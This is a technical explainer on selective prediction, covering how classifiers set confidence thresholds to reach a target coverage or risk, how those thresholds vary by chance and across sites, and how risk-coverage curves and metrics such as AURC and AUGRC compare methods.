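# Selective prediction at a target coverage, and whether its threshold holds at a new site

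## Letting a classifier defer: confidence, coverage and error

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a retina "diseased" or "healthy", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". An ordinary classifier answers every case, even the doubtful ones. In *selective prediction*, the classifier answers only when its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it withholds its answer and passes the case on, usually to a person, which is called *deferral*. The idea dates from the 1950s and is also called "classification with a reject option", "abstention" and "selective classification".

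Medicine is an obvious application of selective prediction. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* places the method between software that runs without supervision and software whose every use a clinician oversees. When the paper was written, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved unsupervised software only for low-risk settings. A selective classifier would handle the easy cases and leave the difficult ones to the clinician.

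The operator often decides beforehand what share of cases the software should answer, since that determines how much work is left for the staff, and then sets the confidence threshold to produce that share. Because the operator chooses the threshold using one population of patients, it may produce a different share of answers, or a different share of wrong answers, at another hospital.

### The parts of a selective classifier

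Later papers have largely kept the definitions of El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The classifier $f$ maps a case $x$ to a class, and the selection function $g$ equals 1 if the system answers and 0 if it defers. In most practical systems $g$ comes from a *confidence score* $\kappa(x)$, a number that ranks cases from most to least certain, and a threshold $\theta$:

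$$g(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \kappa(x) \ge \theta, \qquad g(x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Two numbers describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the classifier answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answered (or "accepted") cases:

$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}.$$

Here $y$ is the true class and $\ell$ is the loss, which in the simplest setting is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. $E$ is an average over the population the cases come from, so coverage and selective risk can both change when the population changes, even if $f$, $\kappa$ and $\theta$ stay the same.

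Suppose a clinic runs a classifier on ten retinal photographs and an expert later determines the correct labels. The classifier's confidence scores, in descending order, are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.52. It is wrong on the photographs with scores of 0.88, 0.66 and 0.52.

| Threshold | Cases answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
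| 0.50 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

Raising the threshold usually lowers the selective risk, but not at every step. Going from 0.70 to 0.80 raises it, because this defers a case that the classifier had right. The clinic can avoid the mistake made with confidence 0.88 only by also deferring three of the classifier's seven correct answers.

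A selective risk means little without the coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a system that defers every case makes no errors. They also prove that, for linear classifiers, there are populations on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must defer every case.

### Where the confidence score comes from

Most neural-network classifiers end in a *softmax* layer, which converts the network's raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one for each class, into positive numbers that sum to 1:

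$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The simplest confidence score is the largest predicted class probability, $\kappa(x) = \max_k p_k$. A network that outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a confidence of 0.7. With two classes and a predicted probability $s$ for one of them, the score is the larger of $s$ and $1 - s$.

*Entropy* uses the whole list of probabilities instead of the top one:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

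The entropy $H$ of the predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally, so the confidence score is $-H$. With two classes, this score and the highest probability rank cases identically, but with three or more they can disagree. For example, (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) is more certain than (0.5, 0.5, 0) by highest probability but less certain by entropy, at 1.00 against 0.69 nats, because the second case rules out one class.

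Both scores depend on the output of a single network, and single networks are often overconfident. An *ensemble* brings in several. The operator trains $M$ networks on the same task from different random starting points and runs all of them on each case. One can average their probability lists and take the highest entry of the average, or one can measure how far the networks disagree. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the usual measure of spread, the variance of the members' outputs around their mean:

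$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2.$$

A large variance means low confidence.

Entropy works with ensembles too, but "averaged entropy" can mean either the average of the networks' entropies or the entropy of their averaged probabilities. Suppose one network gives (0.95, 0.05) and another gives (0.05, 0.95). Each has an entropy of about 0.20, so the average is also 0.20, which suggests confidence. The averaged probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), whose entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two classes. Only the entropy of the averaged probabilities reflects the disagreement between the two networks.

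(El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed an extreme version of deferring on disagreement. In a setting where labels contain no noise, take *every* classifier in a given family that fits all the training cases, and answer only where they are unanimous. They prove that no other strategy with a guarantee of zero errors has higher coverage. A practical ensemble of five or ten networks is a very thin sample of such a family, and it comes with no such guarantee.)

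*Monte Carlo dropout* is a substitute for training many networks that takes less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network, normally only during training. If the operator leaves it on afterwards and runs the same case through the network many times, the outputs vary between passes, much as they vary between members of an ensemble. Rabanser describes the version that averages the probabilities over the passes and takes the highest. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, instead used the negative of the variance, over the passes, of the output for the most probable class.

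They also compared the dropout score with the plain highest probability. The two gave nearly identical results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the highest probability left an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, against more than 20% for dropout. This shows that the more elaborate score isn't always better, but one comparison on photographs with 2017 networks doesn't settle which score to use on a hospital's scans.

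Only the *ranking* of the scores matters when choosing which cases to answer. If every score in the clinic's list were squared, a threshold of 0.64 would accept the same six cases that 0.80 accepts now. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this point to defend the softmax score against the complaint that its values are not real probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that rescaling the scores without reordering them cannot repair a bad ranking. The ideal score would rank every correct answer above every wrong one, but nobody can expect to have such a score.

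### Chow's rule

The classical answer to how confident a classifier must be to avoid deferring comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, returned to the optimal rule and to the relation between errors and rejections.

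Assume that the operator knows the true class probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and a deferral has a fixed price $\varepsilon$. If the classifier answers case $x$ with the most probable class, the expected cost is the chance that this class is wrong:

$$r(x) = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x).$$

Deferring has the same loss, $\varepsilon$, on every case. The overall loss is an average over cases, and the choice on one case doesn't affect any other, so the best policy minimizes the expected loss on each case separately. It answers if $r(x) < \varepsilon$, defers if $r(x) > \varepsilon$, and can do either in a tie. The equivalent confidence threshold is $1 - \varepsilon$. If the loss from a deferral is a quarter of the loss from an error, the system should answer whenever the highest class probability is above 0.75. With two classes, the system should never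 defer if $\varepsilon$ is above one half, because the more probable class is wrong at most half the time.

This also resolves cases where entropy and the highest probability give different rankings. If all errors are equally bad and the probabilities are correct, the expected error depends only on the highest probability, so (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) is the safer case to answer.

If errors have different costs, the same argument goes through with

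$$r(x) = \min_{\hat y} \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \ell(y, \hat y),$$

the expected cost of the least costly answer. Say that a false alarm costs 1, a missed disease costs 10 and a deferral costs 0.3, and that a patient has an 8% chance of disease. Answering "healthy" has an expected cost of 0.8, and answering "diseased" has one of 0.92. Deferral at 0.3 is cheaper than either, even though "healthy" is 92% likely to be right. A clinic that ranks its cases by the highest probability is therefore assuming, whether or not anyone decided this, that its two kinds of error are equally bad.

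The rule's weak point is that it assumes the probabilities are known. In practice people use a network's estimates, so the rule is only as good as those estimates. The probability $p(y \mid x)$ also depends on the population's class proportions, although the rule has no separate term for them. For example, the same blurred photograph is more likely to show disease in a clinic where disease is common.

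### A price, a target risk or a target coverage

Chow's rule requires penalties for deferring and for making an error, and these are often hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of weighing the disengagement of a car's autopilot against a driving error. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), El-Yaniv and Wiener turned to the trade-off between risk and coverage because of this difficulty. That trade-off allows the problem to be posed in two ways without specifying penalties.

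One can fix a *target risk* $r^*$ and look for the highest coverage at which the selective risk stays within it:

$$\max \ \phi \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \le r^*.$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method picks a threshold from labelled cases so that the true selective risk exceeds the target only with a small probability, which the user chooses. With a target of 1% error on CIFAR-10 and an allowed one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it, the classifier answered 78.6% of held-out images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

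Or one can fix a *target coverage* $c$ and look for the lowest risk:

$$\min \ R \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi \ge c.$$

Setting a target coverage suits an operator limited by staff, such as a clinic whose specialists can read at most 40% of the photographs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, call this the "bounded-coverage model" and say that they know of no earlier formal definition. However, Chow had already offered the idea of minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate in a 1957 abstract, as an alternative to minimising expected cost.

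Franc and colleagues prove that with known probabilities all three problems have the same kind of solution. Answer with the class of lowest expected cost, accept the cases whose expected cost $r(x)$ lies below some cut-off, and defer those above it. (If many cases sit exactly on the cut-off, the system may have to accept a random fraction of them to hit the target.)

The clinic can apply all three policies to the same ranked list. If the penalty for a deferral is 0.25, the confidence threshold is 0.75 and the system answers six cases. A target coverage of 60% gives the same six. If the selective risk may not exceed 15%, the system can answer seven cases, with one error among them. The seventh case has a confidence of 0.74, which implies a 26% chance of error. The system can still accept it because the 15% limit applies to the average over accepted cases, and the safer cases keep that average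 within the limit.

The choice of formulation matters when the population changes. If deferring carries a fixed penalty, the cut-off equals that penalty, whatever the mix of patients. Under a target coverage $c$, the cut-off is a quantile, the level of expected loss below which a share $c$ of *this* population falls. A target risk also ties the cut-off to the mix of cases. At a clinic with harder cases, the classifier would need a different cut-off to keep answering for 60% of patients, even if the class probabilities were exactly right for every patient at both sites.

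### Learning to defer, outlier detection and prediction sets

Selective risk counts errors only among the accepted cases, so it ignores how well the person who receives the deferred cases performs. *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2023) describes *learning to defer*, also known as algorithmic triage, as an approach in which the learning algorithm accounts for how well the human decision makers perform. At a threshold of 0.80, the clinic's classifier answers six cases with one error and defers four. If a specialist gets two of those four wrong, the total is three errors in ten, the same as when the classifier answers all ten. A system that learns to defer is meant to send the specialist the cases on which the specialist does better than the classifier, which aren't always the ones with the lowest confidence.

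*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph from an unfamiliar camera or a picture of something other than a retina. But a case can be perfectly familiar and still ambiguous. Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, object that a separately trained outlier detector leaves the model to make predictions for common types of patient whose outcomes vary widely. Their own model, which they tested on intensive-care patients, handles both problems with one condition. It answers only if

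$$\ell^*(x) < \delta - \frac{\lambda}{p(x)},$$

where $\ell^*(x)$ is the expected loss of the best available answer, $\delta$ is the price of deferral, $p(x)$ measures how common such patients are, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that the developer tunes. For common patients the last term is negligible and Chow's rule remains. As patients get rarer the right-hand side shrinks, and eventually the model defers however small the expected loss appears.

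*Conformal prediction* deals with doubt by giving a longer answer. For each case it outputs a set of classes, and it uses a calibration sample to make the sets large enough that

$$\Pr\{y \in \Gamma(x)\} \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

provided that the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration sample (roughly, that they come from the same source in no particular order). The literature calls this probability "coverage" as well, which is unfortunate, because it has nothing to do with the share of cases answered. *Label coverage* is a safer name for it. A program that outputs the set {diseased, healthy} for every patient has a label coverage of 100% and is no use to anyone.

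Confusing label coverage with coverage is dangerous when both apply to one system. Rabanser notes that deferring whenever the prediction set is too large turns conformal prediction into selective prediction. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 60 get a set with both classes and are deferred, while 40 get a single class, which is wrong for 10 of them. The sets contain the truth for 90 patients, so label coverage is the guaranteed 90%. But only 40 patients get an answer, so coverage is 40%, and the selective risk is 10 in 40, or 25%. A guarantee over all patients therefore need not hold for those who get an answer. For this reason, Feng and colleagues estimate label coverage among the accepted cases alone, with a confidence interval from held-out data.

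## Setting a threshold for a target coverage

An operator who wants the classifier to answer a share $c$ of cases needs the confidence score that a share $c$ of the population reaches. Nobody can score the whole population, so the operator estimates this number from a sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, give the usual recipe:

1. Set aside $n$ cases that played no part in training the classifier.
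2. Run the classifier on them and record each confidence score.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $k = cn$ from the top as the threshold. (This is the $100(1-c)$ percentile.)
4. From then on, answer a new case if its score is at or above the threshold, and defer it otherwise.

The clinic has ten photographs and a target of 60%, so the threshold is the sixth-highest score, 0.81. Any value above 0.74 and up to 0.81 would accept the same six photographs. Statistical software often interpolates between neighbouring scores and might return 0.78, which would accept a new photograph with a score of 0.79 that a threshold of 0.81 would reject.

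None of the four steps uses the correct labels, so the clinic could set its threshold on last month's photographs before any expert has read them. It would then know roughly what share of cases the classifier will answer, but not how many of the answers will be wrong.

### Tied scores and reused training cases

In step 4, coverage may miss the target if several cases have exactly the threshold score. Suppose the confidence score is the share of five networks that agree on the class, and that 50% of cases score 1.0, 30% score 0.8 and 20% score 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 gives 80% coverage if the rule accepts scores *at* the threshold, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's does. It gives 50% if the rule accepts only scores *above* it, as in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024). No threshold gives 70%, so an operator who needs that coverage can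 accept a random two thirds of the cases that score 0.8, or break the ties with a second score, such as the networks' average probability.

Tied scores probably explain an odd result in Pugnana and Ruggieri's tests. One method they tested, from *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), gives the network an extra output for "abstain" and uses that output as the score. On a dataset of credit-card customers, this method answered 99.2% of the test cases whether the target coverage was 75%, 80%, 85% or 90%. Four different percentiles are very unlikely to produce the same coverage unless a large block of cases has nearly the same score.

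Step 1 matters more because networks are usually more confident on the cases they learned from than on new ones, so a percentile of the training scores is too high a threshold for new cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this effect on CIFAR-10, using the highest softmax probability as the score. With the threshold set on the training images, the classifier answered only 68% of the test images for a target of 80%, and 82% for a target of 95%. Coverage fell short of all six targets they tested, by an average of 12 percentage points.

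### How much coverage varies by chance

Even with fresh cases from the right population, the realised coverage will differ from the target, because the threshold depends on which $n$ cases were sampled. If the scores are independent draws and never tie, a short argument gives the size of this variation.

Let $C$ be the share of the population at or above the threshold. $C$ comes out below some value $x$ exactly when the threshold is too high, and that happens when at least $k$ of the $n$ held-out cases belong to the most confident share $x$ of the population. The number of held-out cases from that group is binomial, so

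$$\Pr(C < x) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} x^j (1-x)^{n-j}.$$

This is the distribution function of a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. For example, with $n = 100$ and a target of 80%, the coverage falls below 75% only if 80 or more of the 100 held-out cases come from the most confident three quarters of the population. The probability of this is about 15%.

The mean of the distribution is $k/(n+1)$, slightly below the target, and the standard deviation is

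$$\sqrt{\frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

Neither the classifier nor the confidence score appears in these formulas, so a better network doesn't reduce the variation. Only using more held-out cases does, and halving the variation takes four times as many cases.

| Held-out cases | Standard deviation at an 80% target | Range containing 95% of realised coverages | Hoeffding margin (95%) |
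|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 71% to 87% | ±13.6 points |
| 140 | 3.4 points | 72% to 86% | ±11.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77% to 82% | ±4.3 points |

The last column shows Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the coverage lies within $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the target. They derive it from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. The guarantee is simpler than the Beta distribution but much too cautious here, because it allows for the worst case at every target.

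An operator who checks the coverage on a finite number of new cases adds a second source of chance. If there are $m$ of them, the standard deviation of the observed share is about

$$\sqrt{c(1-c)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)}.$$

With 100 held-out cases and 100 new ones, the standard deviation of coverage at an 80% target is 5.7 points. A hospital that expected 80% and finds that the software answered for 74 of its first 100 patients has no reason yet to think its patients differ from the held-out cases.

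Pugnana, Perini and colleagues tested how closely the percentile rule hits its target when the population doesn't change. They ran 18 selective methods on 44 datasets of images and tables, splitting each dataset at random into training, calibration, validation and test cases. On two-class problems, the methods reached the full target 40% to 57% of the time, about what one would expect if coverage lands above or below the target by chance. Allowing a shortfall of one percentage point raised the best method's success rate to 89%, and when five points were allowed, two methods never failed. The test counted only shortfalls, so a method that answered far too many cases would have passed. Still, misses of more than ten points were rare, and the rule seems to work about as well as expected from the arithmetic.

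### A fixed threshold or a ranked batch

Another way to answer 80% of cases is to wait until a batch has arrived, rank it by confidence and answer the top 80%. This needs no held-out sample and guarantees 80% coverage on any population, apart from rounding.

When the clinic ranks each batch, the cut-off changes from batch to batch. Suppose the clinic, with its threshold of 0.81, receives ten unusually poor photographs one morning and only three reach 0.81. With the fixed threshold, the model answers three and sends the specialist seven instead of the planned four. With ranking, the model still answers six and sends the specialist four, but the sixth answer may have a confidence of only 0.65. If the scores are accurate probabilities, that answer has a 35% chance of being wrong, although the clinic meant to accept no single answer with a risk above 19%.

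Ranking also makes the decision on one patient depend on who else is in the batch, so the same photograph could get an answer in one batch and a deferral in another. The software can't answer any case until it has scored the whole batch. This delay doesn't matter for a screening programme that reads its images overnight, but an ambulance crew can't wait for the next 99 patients.

Researchers often evaluate selective prediction by ranking, because they have the whole test set available. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next mathematics question correctly. They sorted the predictions by their variance under Monte Carlo dropout and dropped the most uncertain 20%. Accuracy on the rest rose by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points across three models, and the dropped predictions were wrong about one and a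 half times as often as those kept. This is evidence that the variance is useful for ranking predictions, but it can't show whether a fixed threshold would have produced 80% coverage, because the procedure set the coverage in advance. Mitton and colleagues suggest that a teaching platform could use the variance as a gate, letting confident predictions through one at a time. That would need a fixed threshold, which their experiment didn't test.

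### Setting the threshold for a target risk

Setting a threshold for a target risk $r^*$ requires labels, unlike setting one for a target coverage. It also requires a margin for sampling error, since a threshold with a low error rate in the sample may have a higher one in the population.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) supply the margin with a binomial bound. Suppose a threshold accepts $m$ labelled cases and the classifier is wrong on $e$ of them. The upper bound $b$ on the true selective risk is the solution of

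$$\sum_{i=0}^{e} \binom{m}{i} b^i (1-b)^{m-i} = \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of being wrong that the operator will tolerate. In words, $b$ is the error rate at which so few errors would turn up with probability only $\delta$. For a target of 5% and a $\delta$ of 5%, consider a threshold that accepts 200 cases. If the true error rate were 5%, four errors or fewer would occur 2.6% of the time, and five or fewer 6.2% of the time. The threshold therefore passes with four errors and fails with five, although five errors in 200 is only 2.5%.

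The operator doesn't know which threshold to test, so the algorithm searches for it:

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence and try the score of the middle case as the threshold.
2. Compute the bound $b$ from the cases at or above it.
3. If $b$ is below $r^*$, move the threshold halfway down, to answer more cases. If not, move it halfway up.
4. Repeat until the search has narrowed to one case. With $N$ labelled cases, this takes about $\log_2 N$ steps.

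Each step adds a chance that a lucky sample makes the error rate look lower than it is. The algorithm therefore divides $\delta$ equally among the steps, which keeps the chance that any bound fails below $\delta$. With 250 labelled cases there are eight steps, so each bound is allowed a 0.6% chance of failing instead of 5%. The threshold that accepts 200 of the cases is now allowed at most two errors.

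This halving search would be sure to find the best threshold if the bound always fell as the threshold rose. It doesn't always, partly because errors can rank high and partly because a high threshold leaves few cases, which loosens the bound. The search can therefore lose some coverage or miss the target, but the bound it returns is still valid. The guarantee applies to that bound, and Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the bound may be far from the target if the confidence score is badly skewed.

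In their published tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the error rate on fresh images stayed below the bound every time, but the bounds are tighter than the formula allows. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, they report a bound of 0.99%. The error rate was 0.79% on the accepted 78% of about 5,000 labelled images, which is 31 errors in some 3,900 cases. With $\delta = 0.001$, the formula gives a bound of about 1.3% for those counts, even before dividing $\delta$ among the steps. If the true error rate were 0.99%, 31 errors or fewer would turn up about 12% of the time, rather than 0.1%. The method is sound, but the reported coverages are probably higher than a one-in-a-thousand guarantee would permit.

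Pugnana, Perini and colleagues later applied the search to 16 of their methods, again with $\delta$ at one in a thousand. They set the targets relative to the error rate of always guessing the most common class. When the target was at least half that rate, the methods met it easily. When it was a tenth of that rate, the best method's error was about a third of the target on average, while the worst method's was nearly three times the target. They conclude that the search often fails when the target is strict. This is probably because no threshold meets the target when the ranking is poor, so the search returns one whose bound is above the target. An operator should compare the returned bound with the target before using the threshold.

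### Training a network for one coverage level

The methods so far take a finished classifier and add a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv argued in 2019 that a network should know during training which share of cases it will have to answer, much as a student who may skip half the exam questions does better to study half the topics well. Their SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs, or "heads". One predicts the class, one produces a selection score $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary head predicts the class for every case and is there only for training. The training loss is

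$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left[\hat r(f,g) + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \hat\phi)^2\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\hat r(h).$$

Here $\hat r(f,g)$ is the average loss weighted by the selection scores, $\hat\phi$ is the average selection score, and $\hat r(h)$ is the auxiliary head's ordinary loss. The middle term penalises the network when $\hat\phi$ falls below the target coverage. Without the auxiliary head, the network would fit only a subset of the training cases before it had learned useful features. Geifman and El-Yaniv used $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 32$.

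The penalty doesn't guarantee the target coverage. With the built-in cut-off of 0.5 on the selection score, a network trained for 70% coverage answered 77% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and one trained for 95% answered 91%. SelectiveNet therefore also needs the percentile rule, applied to its selection scores on held-out cases. With it, the error rate on CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network using the softmax score. On photographs of cats and dogs, the rates were 0.35% and 0.68%. On pictures of house numbers at 95% coverage, there was no difference.

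SelectiveNet requires a new network for each target coverage, but training for the exact target may help less than that requirement suggests. Geifman and El-Yaniv also took networks trained for one coverage and moved their thresholds to another. When they set the network trained for 90% to answer 80% of cases, its error rate was 0.79%, no worse than that of the network trained for 80%. It was clearly worse only at 70%, where its error rate was 0.51%, against 0.32% for the network trained for 70%. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) makes a criticism that fits this result, which is that SelectiveNet never leaves a case out during training. A selection score of 0.3, for example, only gives the case less weight.

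*Self-Adaptive Training* reported an error of 1.93% at 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, against 2.43% for SelectiveNet. But its network also had a lower error at full coverage (6.05% against 6.79%), so part of the gain came from a more accurate network rather than better selection. The paper took its figures for rival methods from the earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods.

Most of these differences disappeared in the comparison on 44 datasets. An ensemble of ordinary networks, using the average of their highest softmax probabilities as the score, ranked first at every target coverage. At each target, at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it, and a single network with the softmax score was close behind. SelectiveNet was among the methods that did significantly worse at least once. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues advise caution about claims that the newer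 methods are superior, and there seems little reason to retrain an existing classifier for a particular coverage.

### Cross-fitted thresholds

Holding out cases for the threshold leaves fewer for training, which hurts when data are scarce. Pugnana and Ruggieri's method, SCross, uses every case for both. It splits the data into $K$ parts (five by default), trains a classifier on all but one part, scores the part left out, and repeats this until every case has a score from a classifier that never saw it. The threshold is a percentile of the pooled scores, and the final classifier trains on all the data. SCross also splits the pooled scores into two random halves, takes the percentile of each, and combines the results:

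$$\tilde\theta = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\hat\theta + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\frac{\bar\theta_1 + \bar\theta_2}{2},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the percentile of all the scores and $\bar\theta_1$ and $\bar\theta_2$ are those of the halves. This reduces the variance of the estimate, but only in a second-order term, so the standard deviations in the table above would hardly change.

The pooled scores come from classifiers trained on less data than the final one, so if the final one is more confident, the threshold will be too low. This may explain why SCross with two parts answered 92% of the cats and dogs test photographs at a target of 80%. It can't explain why SCross answered only 72% with ten parts. With the default of five, it answered 85%, and training took nearly six times as long as for a plain held-out percentile.

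On tabular data, both approaches did well when the test cases came from the same period as the training cases. On three such datasets, SCross and the held-out percentile both came within one point of an 80% target. On four loan datasets, the test cases were later than the training cases, and coverage missed the target by about 1 to 11 points. Pugnana and Ruggieri suggest that the two datasets with the largest shortfalls suffered because defaults were rare in them, which makes extreme percentiles hard to estimate. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the 20th percentile isn't extreme and the smaller of the two datasets had 37,100 training cases, enough to keep chance variation to about 0.2 points. On the largest loan dataset, with 1.36 million training cases, chance variation is about 0.03 points, but both methods answered 88% of the later loans instead of 80%.

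## Risk-coverage curves and the numbers drawn from them

Each threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the *risk-coverage curve*. Researchers use it to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold first, and they often reduce it to one number, the area under the curve.

### Building a curve from ten cases

Suppose the clinic runs its classifier on ten new photographs and ranks them by confidence. An expert's labels show that the classifier was wrong on the 6th, 9th and 10th. To build the curve, the clinic accepts the top case, then the top two, and so on, and computes the selective risk at each step.

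| Cases accepted | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Selective risk, perfect ranking | Errors as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10% to 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 0% | 10% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 0% | 10% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The curve stays at zero up to 50% coverage and jumps at the sixth case, which the classifier gets wrong. It falls over the next two cases, which are correct, then rises to 30% at full coverage, the error rate when the classifier answers every case.

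The fifth column keeps the classifier and its three errors but assumes a confidence score that puts the errors last. Rabanser and Papernot give the general formula. If $a$ is the accuracy at full coverage, the lowest possible selective risk at coverage $c$ is zero up to $c = a$ and $1 - a/c$ beyond it. At 80% coverage the clinic already achieves this minimum, so only a more accurate classifier could lower its error rate there. Even a score equal to the true chance of error can fall short of the perfect ranking. If every photograph had the same 30% chance of a wrong answer, no score could tell the errors apart in advance. (Rabanser and Papernot also break the distance between the two curves down into its causes, such as noisy labels and poor ranking.)

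### Four areas

The *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC, is the average of the selective risks $R_k$ over all $n$ steps:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.$$

The clinic's AURC is 0.096. A perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.065, and the difference of 0.031 is the *excess AURC*. The last column of the table gives the *generalized risk*, which divides the errors among accepted cases by the number of all cases instead of the number accepted. Its average, 0.080, is the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve*, or AUGRC. This means that, averaged over the ten possible thresholds, 8% of all cases get a wrong answer that nobody checks. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed AUGRC as a replacement for AURC.

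AURC falls when a classifier makes fewer errors or ranks its errors lower in confidence. A random ranking has, on average, the same selective risk at every coverage, so its AURC equals the error rate. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of cases and assigns confidence at random therefore has an AURC of 0.05. This is much better than the clinic's 0.096, although the classifier's scores are useless for deciding which cases to defer.

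Researchers introduced the excess AURC to measure the quality of the ranking independently of accuracy, but it still partly depends on accuracy. In a large sample with error rate $e$, a random ranking has an excess of $-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$. This is 0.25 at a 30% error rate and 0.049 at 5%, although both rankings are equally uninformative. Cattelan and Silva's normalized version divides the excess by that of a random ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The clinic's normalized value is 0.13.

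None of these areas replaces reading the curve at the coverage the operator will use. Suppose a second classifier is wrong on the 7th, 8th and 10th cases. Its AURC of 0.092 is slightly better than that of the clinic's classifier and its AUGRC is the same, but at 80% coverage it makes two errors in eight answers, while the clinic's makes one.

### AURC or AUGRC?

Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as the right measure at a fixed threshold, because a patient who has received an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. But they object to averaging it over thresholds. They argue that before a threshold is chosen, the relevant quantity is the chance of a silent failure, meaning a prediction that is both wrong and accepted.

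The two averages give a single error very different weights. An error at rank $t$ adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k} \quad \text{to AURC and} \quad \frac{n-t+1}{n^2} \quad \text{to AUGRC.}$$

AUGRC counts an error once for every threshold that would accept it, while AURC also gives the error more weight at thresholds that accept few other cases. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the large-sample AURC weight, which is $-\ln p$ for an error with a share $p$ of cases ranked above it. These weights average 1 over all cases, so AURC is the error rate reweighted towards confident cases. The corresponding weight in AUGRC is $1-p$.

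| Share of cases ranked above the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Because of these weights, AURC can be better for a classifier that is less accurate and ranks its answers less well. Suppose two classifiers each rank ten cases from most to least confident. Classifier A is wrong on the 1st and 10th, and classifier B on the 4th, 5th and 6th. A is more accurate and also ranks better, since the correct answer is ranked higher in 50% of its pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, against 43% for B. Yet A has the higher (worse) AURC, 0.303 against 0.259, because its most confident answer is wrong. AUGRC is lower for A, as it should be, at 0.11 against 0.18 for B.

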